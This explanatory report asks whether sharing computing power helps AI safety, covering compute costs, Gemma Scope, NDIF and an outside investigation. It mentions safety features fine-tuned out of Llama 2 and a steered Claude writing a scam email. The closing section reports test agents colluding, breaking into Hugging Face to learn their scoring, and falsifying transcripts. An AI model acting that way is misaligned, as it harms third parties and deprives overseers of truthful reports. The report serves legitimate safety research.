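# Does sharing computing power help AI safety or spread dangerous capability?

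## What sharing compute means, and the two arguments about it

Compute is the computing power used to train or run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the specialised chips that supply it. Private companies hold most of it, so governments, charities and some of those companies give researchers chip time free or below the market price. People who study AI disagree about whether this makes the technology safer.

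In October 2026 a new company, National Compute, planned to donate $100 million of compute credits (prepaid chip time) to the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for speeding up science with AI, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, a Romanian account of a Politico story. National Compute's co-founder, Anjney Midha, thinks there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. That would appeal to readers who worry about a few firms controlling AI, but it is close to the worst case for those who think every additional developer is another chance for a dangerous model to escape control.

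People cite safety both for and against sharing compute. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, lends out a cluster of 80 Nvidia A100 chips because, as it explains in *Compute Cluster*, cost keeps many researchers outside industry from doing advanced safety research, meaning work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. But when the US government was planning a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give academics compute, Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, warned that criminals, propagandists or autocratic governments could misuse models built with it. The NAIRR is an example of public compute, which Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, define loosely as using government funds to provide compute to particular groups.

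### What compute buys, and what it costs

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, the model makes predictions about a large amount of data, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Running a model, or inference, uses the parameters to answer a query without changing them.

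Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Anyone who knows what hardware a developer used can estimate the total:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

The peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, is 990 trillion operations a second, the figure that Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use in their own estimates. Real jobs reach only part of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At 40% of peak, one H100 running for one hour gives

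1 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

Funders usually grant compute in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour), so multiplying a grant by this figure gives the amount of training it allows. The 40% is an assumption. Sastry and colleagues assume 30%, which lowers the figure to about 1.1 × 10^18 per GPU-hour.

A second estimate starts from the model instead of the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

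Developers cut text into tokens, each often a short word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Inference needs only the first 2. A model with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text thus needs about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 30,000 H100-hours. That comes to about $170,000 at $5.60 an hour, the price that Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024. Rental prices change, so all the dollar conversions in this section are rough. Both formulas also describe only a single run. Developers carry out many smaller experiments and some failed runs as well, so Heim and Anderljung treat the compute for the final run as a lower bound on what a model took to develop.

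Studying a finished model can cost far less than training one. Heim and Anderljung cite an estimate of $9 million to $23 million for training PaLM, Google's 2022 language model. They estimate that a study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 used less than $100 of compute. By their reckoning, it involved perhaps 10,000 prompts and 10,000 replies of about 20 tokens each, which would cost $24 at OpenAI's prices.

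The bias study was cheap because OpenAI hosted the model and sold access to it. Hosting a model oneself can cost much more. BLOOM, an open-weight model (anyone can download, run and modify its parameters), has 176 billion parameters and needs more than 350 gigabytes of memory to run. Heim and Anderljung (2022) pointed out in *Future of Compute Review*, their evidence to a British government review, that a server large enough for BLOOM cost over $199,000 when the server was released. Hosted access is also often black-box, meaning that the researcher sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access, which exposes the computations inside the model, generally requires either the researcher's own chips or a host willing to provide that access.

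In October 2026, Google offered up to 200 European researchers a total of $3 million in credits, according to The News' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models*. If all 200 places fill, each researcher would get $15,000, enough for some 2,700 H100-hours at the 2024 price, or about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. That is plenty for fine-tuning, but less than a tenth of what training the 7-billion-parameter model above would take. National Compute's $100 million would buy about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10^25. A single group given the whole donation could therefore train roughly one GPT-4, but projects sharing it across a national science programme would each have far less compute.

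### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Supporters often describe shared compute as a way to democratise AI. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that AI companies use the word for four aims: letting more people use AI, help develop it, share in its profits, and have a say in its governance. They wrote about AI in general, and the risks look rather different under each aim when compute is what's being shared.

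Compute shared for use consists of chips for running models that already exist. Sharing it creates no new capability but may give more people access to an existing one, and whether that is wise depends on the model. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI tools for drug discovery. Few people other than pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from having these tools, but anyone who had them could use them to search for toxins.

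Most of the argument about compute belongs under development, because building and modifying models takes large numbers of chips. Seger and colleagues list two quite different benefits under development, faster innovation and outside evaluation of models. A research council that funds "development" may therefore be paying for safety research, capability research (work that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply), or both in one project. Seger and colleagues also observe that a shortage of compute limits what malicious people can build or modify. They ask for a risk-benefit analysis before anyone hands out a large amount of compute, as they do for decisions to publish a model.

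Profits are the easiest part of AI to share without sharing compute. Cheaper chips may help new firms compete, but a government can also tax AI companies and redistribute the money. Someone who cares mainly about who gets rich from AI therefore has little need to share compute or take on the risks of doing so. Seger's shorter essay, *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, widens this category from profits to benefits in general, which brings it closer to sharing the use of AI.

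Governance differs in kind from the other three because it concerns who decides on access, and those people may well choose less of it. Seger compares this to speed limits, restrictions on firearms and controls on medicines, which democracies adopt to stop individuals from doing as they like. If a properly consulted public decided that nobody should publish the parameters of a certain kind of model, funding a laboratory to train and publish one would democratise development but override democratic governance. Seger finds this irony in the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its maker, Stability AI, justified publishing the model as an alternative to control by a "centralised, unelected entity", but the company was itself unelected and decided for everyone that a dual-use system, one with both beneficial and harmful applications, should be freely available.

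The conflict is only partial. The podcast host Daniel Filan suggested to Seger that the release of ChatGPT had taught the public what language models can do, and so had helped people form views on how to regulate them. Seger agreed that an informed public needs some contact with the technology, but she sees a problem when that public later asks for a restriction. A compute grant can make this problem worse, because an agency can cancel next year's allocation but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Democratising compute, in the sense of letting more people use large amounts of it, is thus a policy that a democracy might adopt or reject.

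### The two arguments

The case for sharing compute on safety grounds needs three things to be true.

1. Researchers outside the AI companies cannot do important safety research because they lack compute.
2. When they receive compute, they use it for that research, including the scrutiny of advanced models.
3. Somebody with the power to change how companies build, release or use models acts on what they find.

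The case that sharing compute spreads dangerous capability needs two.

4. Lack of compute is what now stops some people from producing or operating something hazardous.
5. Shared compute reaches those people, either directly or through what its recipients publish.

Supporters of shared compute often add that it would reduce a few companies' control over AI. This separate benefit could hold even if premise 3 were false.

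Premise 1 is true of some research and false of other research. In their British evidence, Heim and Anderljung worried that the gap in compute between universities and companies would leave powerful models with too little outside scrutiny. Yet the GPT-3 bias study cost almost nothing, and people who test the newest models tend to complain of shortages of things other than compute. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. In November 2026, OpenAI promised four outside evaluators things that donated chips could not have provided, including unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with its engineers (ITPro,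 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

Some advocates of public compute accept the point. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023) supported a national computing resource for academics partly because it would let them scrutinise frontier models, but suggested that access to the companies' own models might serve that purpose more directly. They wanted the British resource to offer both computing power and structured access, in which outsiders use or inspect a model through a controlled interface without holding its parameters.

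Premise 2 depends on how people use compute, since a GPU-hour is as useful for capability research as for safety research. Sastry and colleagues expect the overwhelming majority of academic and nonprofit recipients to work on public goods and socially beneficial technology, which seems plausible but covers far more than safety. They suggest that governments aim grants more narrowly through differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. They add that compute is of little use without skilled people to run it. Heim and Anderljung ask whether researchers would do better with money, which they could spend on staff, data or chips as they saw fit. Two arguments for giving compute instead are that a national fund, buying in bulk, can negotiate lower prices than a university department, and that university procurement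 is slow.

Premise 3 gets the least attention, perhaps because no grant can guarantee it. Seger and colleagues note that the case for outside evaluation assumes that more people looking at a model will find more flaws, and that safer technology will follow. The second part depends on a company or a regulator acting on what they find. A researcher may use donated compute to discover a serious weakness and publish it, but the company may still change nothing.

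On the other side, premise 4 is stronger than the claim that compute is useful for doing harm. Someone with bad intentions may already have enough compute, or enough money to rent it, but lack expertise, data or a laboratory. The relevant risk is the marginal risk, meaning the risk a grant adds beyond what the same people could do without it.

Premise 5 could come true in at least three ways. First, a recipient may be malicious, or may lie about a project to get the chips. Second, a well-meaning recipient may do reckless work. Sastry and colleagues want oversight of subsidised compute because poorly overseen science funding has subsidised unjustifiably risky research in other fields. Third, a careful recipient may publish a model that somebody else misuses. Heim and Anderljung raised this concern in their comments on the NAIRR, because academics will naturally want to share what they build.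 Restricting a release to trusted colleagues may not prevent misuse. Seger and colleagues recount that in 2023 Meta gave the parameters of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and a week later the parameters were on a public file-sharing network.

Both arguments can be sound. A single programme could provide compute for good audits in one department and for a hazardous model in another. It would then matter how much of each the programme supported, and whether conditions on access could allow the audits while preventing the hazardous model.

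### Three hazards and the compute each needs

Whether premises 4 and 5 hold depends heavily on which hazard one has in mind.

New frontier models need the most compute by far. In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order, since revoked, that required companies to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. At the H100 rate above, that is about 70 million GPU-hours, or eight years on a cluster of 1,000 H100s. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this much compute would cost at least $100 million. That minimum looks low, because the inputs they list give about $100 million for GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and so about $500 million for 10^26. Compute is therefore the obstacle for almost everyone outside the largest companies, and premise 4 holds. Premise 5 looks weak, because ordinary research grants are thousands of times smaller.

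Narrow scientific models can take far less compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, took less than 10^23 FLOP. The same executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because they might be used to design biological weapons. Training a model with 10^23 FLOP takes 70,000 H100-hours, or three days on the same 1,000-chip cluster, and costs roughly $400,000 at the 2024 price. Public supercomputers can easily supply that much compute to a single project. A university group might be unable to pay for it otherwise, though a government or a wealthy organisation could rent it.

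Heim and Anderljung describe how easily a model of this type can be redirected to harmful use. Scientists instructed an AI system for finding drugs to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and it proposed several that it predicted to be more poisonous than known chemical warfare agents. An attacker would still have had to make the molecules, which takes skills and materials that a compute grant does not provide.

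Modifying an open-weight model takes hardly any compute. Sastry and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers used $200 and one GPU to fine-tune the safety features out of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, after which the model complied with harmful requests in the vast majority of cases. Premise 4 fails here because almost anyone who wants to do this can already afford it. However, while a person with a single chip can run a small model, or a few copies of it, running a very large one, or thousands of copies at once, still takes a data centre, and a stolen or misused allocation could help somewhat with that.

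The sizes matter because the most common proposal for making shared compute safer ties conditions to the amount. In Heim and Anderljung's sketch of a scheme for the NAIRR, a researcher with a small allocation would describe the project and sign a code of conduct, and staff would make spot checks. A large project would go through a longer review, with outside audits or attempts to break the model's safeguards, and might have to offer the finished model through a monitored interface instead of publishing its parameters. Whittlestone and colleagues recommended the same approach to the British government. Tiers like these suit general-purpose models, whose capability rises with the compute used to train them. A biological model could fall below a limit set for language models, so Heim and Anderljung suggested different thresholds for different fields. No threshold would catch the fine-tuning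 of an open-weight model, because even the smallest useful grant provides enough compute for it.

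## Gemma Scope and the National Deep Inference Fabric: what interpretability research costs

A shortage of compute holds back some kinds of independent safety research more than others. Anyone with a credit card can test a commercial model without owning a chip. Interpretability research, the attempt to work out what a model's internal computations mean, can use a fifth as much compute as OpenAI needed to train GPT-3.

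Two projects are meant to spare outsiders that expense. Google DeepMind trained a large set of interpretability tools, called Gemma Scope, and released them for free. A group based at Northeastern University in Boston built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets many researchers experiment on one shared copy of a large model.

### Four kinds of research

The per-token formulas from the previous section give rough costs for typical experiments. The figures below for Pythia, a family of small open-weight language models, come instead from timings in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024).

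| Kind of research | Example | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation through a paid interface | 1,000 long tasks, with a million tokens on each | None (about $10,000 in fees) |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 10 million tokens through a 70-billion-parameter model | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 million tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model | 3 |
| Training from scratch | Pythia with 1 billion parameters | 770 |
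| Training from scratch | Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters | 6,600 |

The evaluation fee assumes a price of $10 per million tokens. The fee is far higher than the cost of the GPT-3 bias study because a model may produce a million tokens on one long task. Evaluators who cannot afford such fees need credits or a discount from the company, and a university cluster would not help them.

Analysing a model's internals takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, so even a one-minute experiment needs two chips with 80 gigabytes each. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, takes up 810 gigabytes and needs eleven such chips.

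Fine-tuning needs even more memory because the chips must also hold the intermediate results used to adjust each parameter. Researchers often reduce this extra memory by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. They also repeat experiments with different data and settings, but 25 runs like the one in the table would still take only 75 H100-hours.

Training from scratch is the only work in the table that a small group would struggle to pay for. A safety researcher might need to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes dangerous material, to test whether leaving it out prevents a model from learning it. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example from computer vision of what happens when nobody does such experiments. Researchers at first credited the success of an image model called CLIP to its training objective, and controlled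 comparisons showed only three years later that they had given the objective too much credit.

Knowing how to tune the training software can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Pythia's developers trained its 1-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100s, the previous generation of Nvidia's data-centre chips, would take 41 days with default software settings and 18 with the best settings they found. These estimates extrapolate from a few training steps, so they don't allow for crashes or false starts. The 6.9-billion-parameter model would take 170 days on the same four chips, even with the best settings.

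### How a sparse autoencoder works

Some interpretability methods need almost no computing power beyond what it takes to run the model. For instance, a researcher can train a simple classifier on a model's internal numbers to see whether it can identify false statements. Sparse autoencoders, the method behind Gemma Scope, need much more computing power because they are meant to find all the concepts a model uses, including ones nobody thought to test for.

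A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters and 42 layers, has about 3,600 activations per token at the end of each layer. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning, since it may be high for several unrelated subjects. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has activations by using a pattern across all 3,600 numbers for each concept, with slight overlap between the patterns.

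A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network trained to recover those patterns. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained the *Gemma Scope* autoencoders in four steps.

1. Run the model on billions of tokens of text and save the activations, x, from one place in the model.
2. Multiply x by a matrix to get a much longer list, of perhaps 131,000 numbers. Each number stands for one candidate concept, or feature. Set every number below a learned threshold to zero (the operation σ), which leaves only a few features active: f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc).
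3. Use the active features to rebuild the original activations: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the pattern for one feature.
4. Adjust the matrices, offsets and thresholds to make the following sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activations. The second is a penalty for using many features at once. A larger λ leaves fewer features active on each token, which makes them easier to interpret but the reconstruction less accurate.

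The features come without labels. A researcher, or another language model, reads the passages on which a feature is most active and guesses what it represents. The researcher can test the guess by holding the feature at a high value while the model runs and watching what happens to the output.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. When a user told Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, although it has no way to forget. After the researchers raised a feature for openness and honesty, it answered accurately. When they raised a feature for scam emails, Claude wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do.

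The same technique might therefore help to catch deception or to switch off a safeguard. Its use against safeguards adds little risk for open-weight models, since cheap fine-tuning can already remove them. Its use for catching deception is still unproven, and Templeton and colleagues caution that they found features that might plausibly be useful for safety but did not show that any of them is.

### What Gemma Scope cost

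Training one autoencoder is affordable. With 131,000 features, the two matrices have about 940 million entries between them, and Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders of this size on 8 billion tokens. The cost of one is

6 × (9.4 × 10^8) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP,

or 32 H100-hours. On eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips, at the speed that Lieberum and colleagues report, it takes about a day.

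This research takes a lot of computing power because it requires training many autoencoders. Features from one layer show only what the model represents at that point, so a researcher needs features from every layer to follow a computation from step to step. Lieberum and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders at three places in each layer of two Gemma 2 models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and in a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. The 9-billion-parameter model alone has 126 such places. At each place they trained several autoencoders with different values of λ. Some autoencoders had a million features and took 16 times as much computation to train as the one above. They released more than 2,000 autoencoders in all.

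They put the total at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so

GPT-3: 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Gemma Scope: 0.2 × (3.15 × 10^23) ≈ 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

A university group that has four H100s for a week, running at 40% of their peak speed, can use

4 × 168 × (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 9.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

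The group would need at least 67 weeks on its four H100s to repeat Gemma Scope. With A100s, which are about a third as fast, it would need four years. In one week with the H100s, it could train about 20 of the 131,000-feature autoencoders, which is enough to study a few layers closely but too few to trace a computation through the whole model.

Storing data may cost more than chip time. Gemma Scope's roughly 45,000 H100-hours would cost about $250,000 at the 2024 rental price, which a large research grant could cover. But Lieberum and colleagues also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22 million gigabytes, so that they could retrain autoencoders without running Gemma again. They calculated that this was much cheaper than regenerating the data, but it might not be for a university. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a common price for cloud storage, 20 pebibytes would cost about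 $450,000 a month.

Google has already trained the autoencoders, and anyone can now download them. Using one takes little more computing power than running Gemma itself, and the 9-billion-parameter model fits on one chip. This is an unusually safe way to share compute, because outsiders get the benefit of 45,000 H100-hours in a form that helps them look inside a model but would be hard to use to make a more capable model. However, they can study only the models and layers that Google chose, and what they learn about a 9-billion-parameter model may not hold for a frontier model.

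Google DeepMind released a successor in December 2025, covering Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. By the developer's own account in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), researchers had used the first release to study hallucinations, identify secrets a model holds and train safer models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), an outside study of how fine-tuning works, introduces the new release as background.

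Google DeepMind has not stated how much compute it used for Gemma Scope's successor. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data for it, five times as much as for the first release, and trained over a trillion parameters, up from hundreds of billions.

Part of the increase came from tools that span several layers at once. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that if every layer connects to every other, the parameters and the arithmetic both grow with the square of the number of layers. They made the arithmetic grow roughly linearly by skipping inactive features, and saved more time by starting from autoencoders they had already trained on single layers. They still built the most complete kind of multi-layer tool only for the two smallest models, presumably because of the computation required.

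### Finding every feature

Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and thought that was probably still orders of magnitude too few. They expected that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more compute than Anthropic had used to train the model. (These estimates appear in *quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity*, a post on the LessWrong forum.) If they are right, no university could afford to find all the features of a frontier model, and doing so would be expensive even for the company that owns it.

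One layer of Gemma 2 9B has roughly 210 million parameters, and the 131,000-feature autoencoder for a single place in that layer has 940 million. The autoencoder takes less compute to train only because it learns from billions of tokens, whereas Google trained Gemma on trillions. This saving is hard to keep if the autoencoder has to represent rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that the less often a concept appears in text, the more features an autoencoder needs before one of them represents it. More features require more compute per token, and a rare concept also takes more text to learn.

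Developers have since reduced the compute needed for training. Besides the savings in Gemma Scope 2, *Group-SAE* (2024) proposes training autoencoders for groups of layers rather than for each layer. It is still unclear whether a complete set of features would be worth having.

Researchers have also become less sure of the method. McDougall and colleagues write that, over the year before the second release, they became less excited about designing new kinds of autoencoder and more interested in using existing ones to debug strange behaviour and in testing whether they beat simpler methods. Researchers still have no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality. One common approach is to have a language model describe each feature, then score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025)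 casts doubt on such scores, because a method that has found real concepts should do better on a trained model than on one with random parameters.

How much compute this research needs therefore depends on its purpose. A researcher who wants to know why a model fails at a particular task may need only a few layers, or a method that uses less compute, so four GPUs may well be enough. Certifying that a model has no hidden intention to deceive would require a nearly complete set of features, since the missing ones might be those that matter. It would be sensible to establish that the method works for this purpose before paying to scale it up.

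### Many researchers, one copy of the model

Free autoencoders do not help a researcher whose chips cannot hold the model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for researchers to share the hardware. On an ordinary university cluster, ten people studying Llama 3.1 405B would each reserve at least eleven chips and load a separate copy of the 810-gigabyte model. NDIF keeps one copy loaded and runs everyone's experiments on it.

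Sharing could save a lot of GPU time. Passing 10 million tokens through Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, or six H100-hours. A researcher who books eleven chips for a week to do this reserves 1,848 GPU-hours, and the chips sit idle for most of them.

Companies that sell access to models share one copy among many customers, who send only text. But interpretability researchers need to run their own code in the middle of the model's computation, and letting strangers run arbitrary code on a shared machine is unsafe. Anthropic's internal tool, Garçon, allows arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model.

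NDIF avoids this problem by accepting a description of the experiment, called an intervention graph, instead of a program. The researcher writes ordinary Python code with a library called NNsight. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the code gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three numbers inside one layer to 10. This can make the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth".

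Before running this code, NNsight records each value and operation as a point in a graph and marks where the graph connects to the model. Connections called getters copy a value out of the model's computation for the researcher's code to use, and connections called setters put a value back in. In the example, a setter inserts the three 10s. The graph cannot contain loops, so an experiment cannot use the output of layer 20 to change layer 10 during the same pass through the model.

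The researcher's computer then sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file. The server splits the model across many chips and gives each chip the whole graph. As the model runs, the chips carry out the researcher's operations at the points the graph specifies, and the server returns only the values the researcher asked to save. The changes apply only to that run and do not alter the stored parameters, so one person's experiment does not affect another's. Researchers can also modify parameters temporarily or train small additions to a model.

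Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a machine reserved for one user, using models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They timed activation patching, a standard experiment in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to learn which of them affect the answer. On the reserved machine, loading time rose almost in proportion to model size. NDIF already had the models loaded, but sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay. As a result, NDIF was slower for very small models and faster from about 3 billion parameters upwards.

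In tests, Petals, an older system that spreads a model across volunteers' computers, matched NDIF at ordinary text processing but was much slower at patching, because it has to send activations to the researcher's computer and back. NDIF hosted a model of 405 billion parameters in a pilot. For someone who could not otherwise load a model that large, being able to do the experiment at all matters more than these differences in speed.

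The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF, which runs mainly on DeltaAI, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NDIF is therefore public compute with a restriction built into the software. Users can examine and alter the models on the server, but they cannot run whatever they like on the chips. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that people could use this access to look for weaknesses to exploit. The added risk seems small, since the models are open-weight and users must have permission from the model's provider. Users cannot study closed models such as Claude through NDIF unless the models' owners adopt the system.

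Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers to see whether cost had been keeping researchers from studying large models. They ranked the models by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40%, although much better open-weight models had become available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a shortage of hardware and engineering skill may be part of the reason.

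Cost may lead researchers to study small models, but they have other reasons to prefer them. A new method is easier to check on a model that is already well understood, and many questions about how these systems work do not require a highly capable one. Relying on small models is more worrying for safety research, because a small model may be incapable of the behaviour a researcher wants to explain, such as deceptive planning.

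### What academics have and what they lack

In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues asked AI researchers at universities what hardware they could use for a single project. Fifty people at 35 institutions answered, most of them PhD students. They could typically use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more access could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for renting chips in the cloud.

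Between 70% and 80% of them used their GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones, and 57% analysed models. Only 17% trained language or vision models of the kind that others build on, and those had fewer than a billion parameters. This is roughly what one would expect from the costs above. Four GPUs are enough for much fine-tuning and analysis, but training from scratch on them is slow, and training a complete set of autoencoders is impractical.

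Two thirds of the respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. Some complained of waiting two or three days for a GPU, and 41% could not combine chips from more than one machine. That limit rules out many experiments on large models, however many chips the cluster has. Most said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware.

The sample is small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited it through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so people unhappy with their compute may have been more likely to reply. The figures are also two and a half years old, though people still rely on them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) cites the four-GPU finding.

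However, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, published a larger survey in 2023, and the hundreds of American AI researchers who responded worried more about talent and data than about compute. This is evidence against the view that chips are the main thing holding academics back, and it supports the case for giving researchers money instead of chips.

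The way researchers choose projects helps reconcile the two results. Someone who has had four GPUs for years will have picked questions that four GPUs can answer and trained students to answer them. If asked what is holding back their current project, they may truthfully say a lack of good students. The projects that would have needed 400 GPUs never began, so nobody reports them as delayed. Researchers who cared most about such projects may have left for companies, where a survey of academics would miss them. Khandelwal and colleagues say that research groups often give up on controlled training experiments because of the cost.

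This argument shows that a survey could miss unmet need, but not that the need exists. If it showed both, we would have to treat complaints about compute and the absence of complaints alike as proof of a shortage. It is also weak evidence that people say they would run bigger experiments with better hardware, because the question leaves out what the hardware would cost. Asking whether they would give up a PhD student's salary for chips of the same value would be more informative. Neither survey was limited to safety researchers, whose needs may differ from those of the field as a whole.

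Researchers' behavior when compute becomes cheaper is probably better evidence than their statements. Usage of shared machines in the United States provides some of that evidence. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three quarters of the computing time. These figures cover every science, so they provide little direct evidence about AI safety. But they suggest that even free chips go mainly to people who already have technical staff, help with applications and time away from teaching.

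NDIF and Gemma Scope allow a narrower test, because they spare researchers most of the engineering as well as the cost of the chips. If cost kept interpretability researchers on weak models, the share of papers about such models should fall as more researchers use these services. If the share stays near 60%, the researchers were probably using weak models by choice.

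## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack: access to the model or access to chips

Gemma Scope and NDIF help only with models whose parameters anyone can download. When a closed model misbehaves, outsiders need its owner's permission to examine it, however many chips they have.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published their results on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their work is a good test of whether investigators lack compute or access,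 because OpenAI gave them an unusual amount of compute.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill with a test called ExploitGym and intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate with each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. The rest were probably all copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI offers to the public.

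METR concluded that the agents were trying to cheat. The designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring system. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They also learned to falsify parts of the transcripts of their work because they expected a scorer to read them, although as far as METR could tell, no such check existed. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

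OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators agreed to leave out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents might have done something worse, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes would help.

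OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also admits that the investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices, though they stand by their findings.

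### Which limits more compute would have removed

The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free GPT-5.6 Sol credits in six days. At the 2024 rental price, the same amount would pay for about 71,000 H100-hours, more than Google needed for Gemma Scope. The investigators used so many credits because the evidence was too long for them to read. It included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search for particular kinds of behaviour.

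Speed mattered as well. Suppose the average transcript was 5 million tokens long. Searching all of them for the 12 kinds of behaviour on METR's list would mean processing

12 × 1,300 × (5 × 10^6) ≈ 7.8 × 10^10 tokens.

OpenAI at first limited the investigators to 40 million tokens a minute, so the searches would take 33 hours. By the last visit it had raised the limit to 400 million, which would cut the time to just over three hours. A university group paying for its own compute might well have run out.

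The most serious gaps were missing transcripts, which chips could not have replaced. On the second visit, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They took a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one, but failed for most of the messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, which METR estimates covers a little over 90%.

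More chips would have given the investigators more analysis to read without giving them more time to think. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the 12 kinds of behaviour the investigators did not have time to go through much of it.

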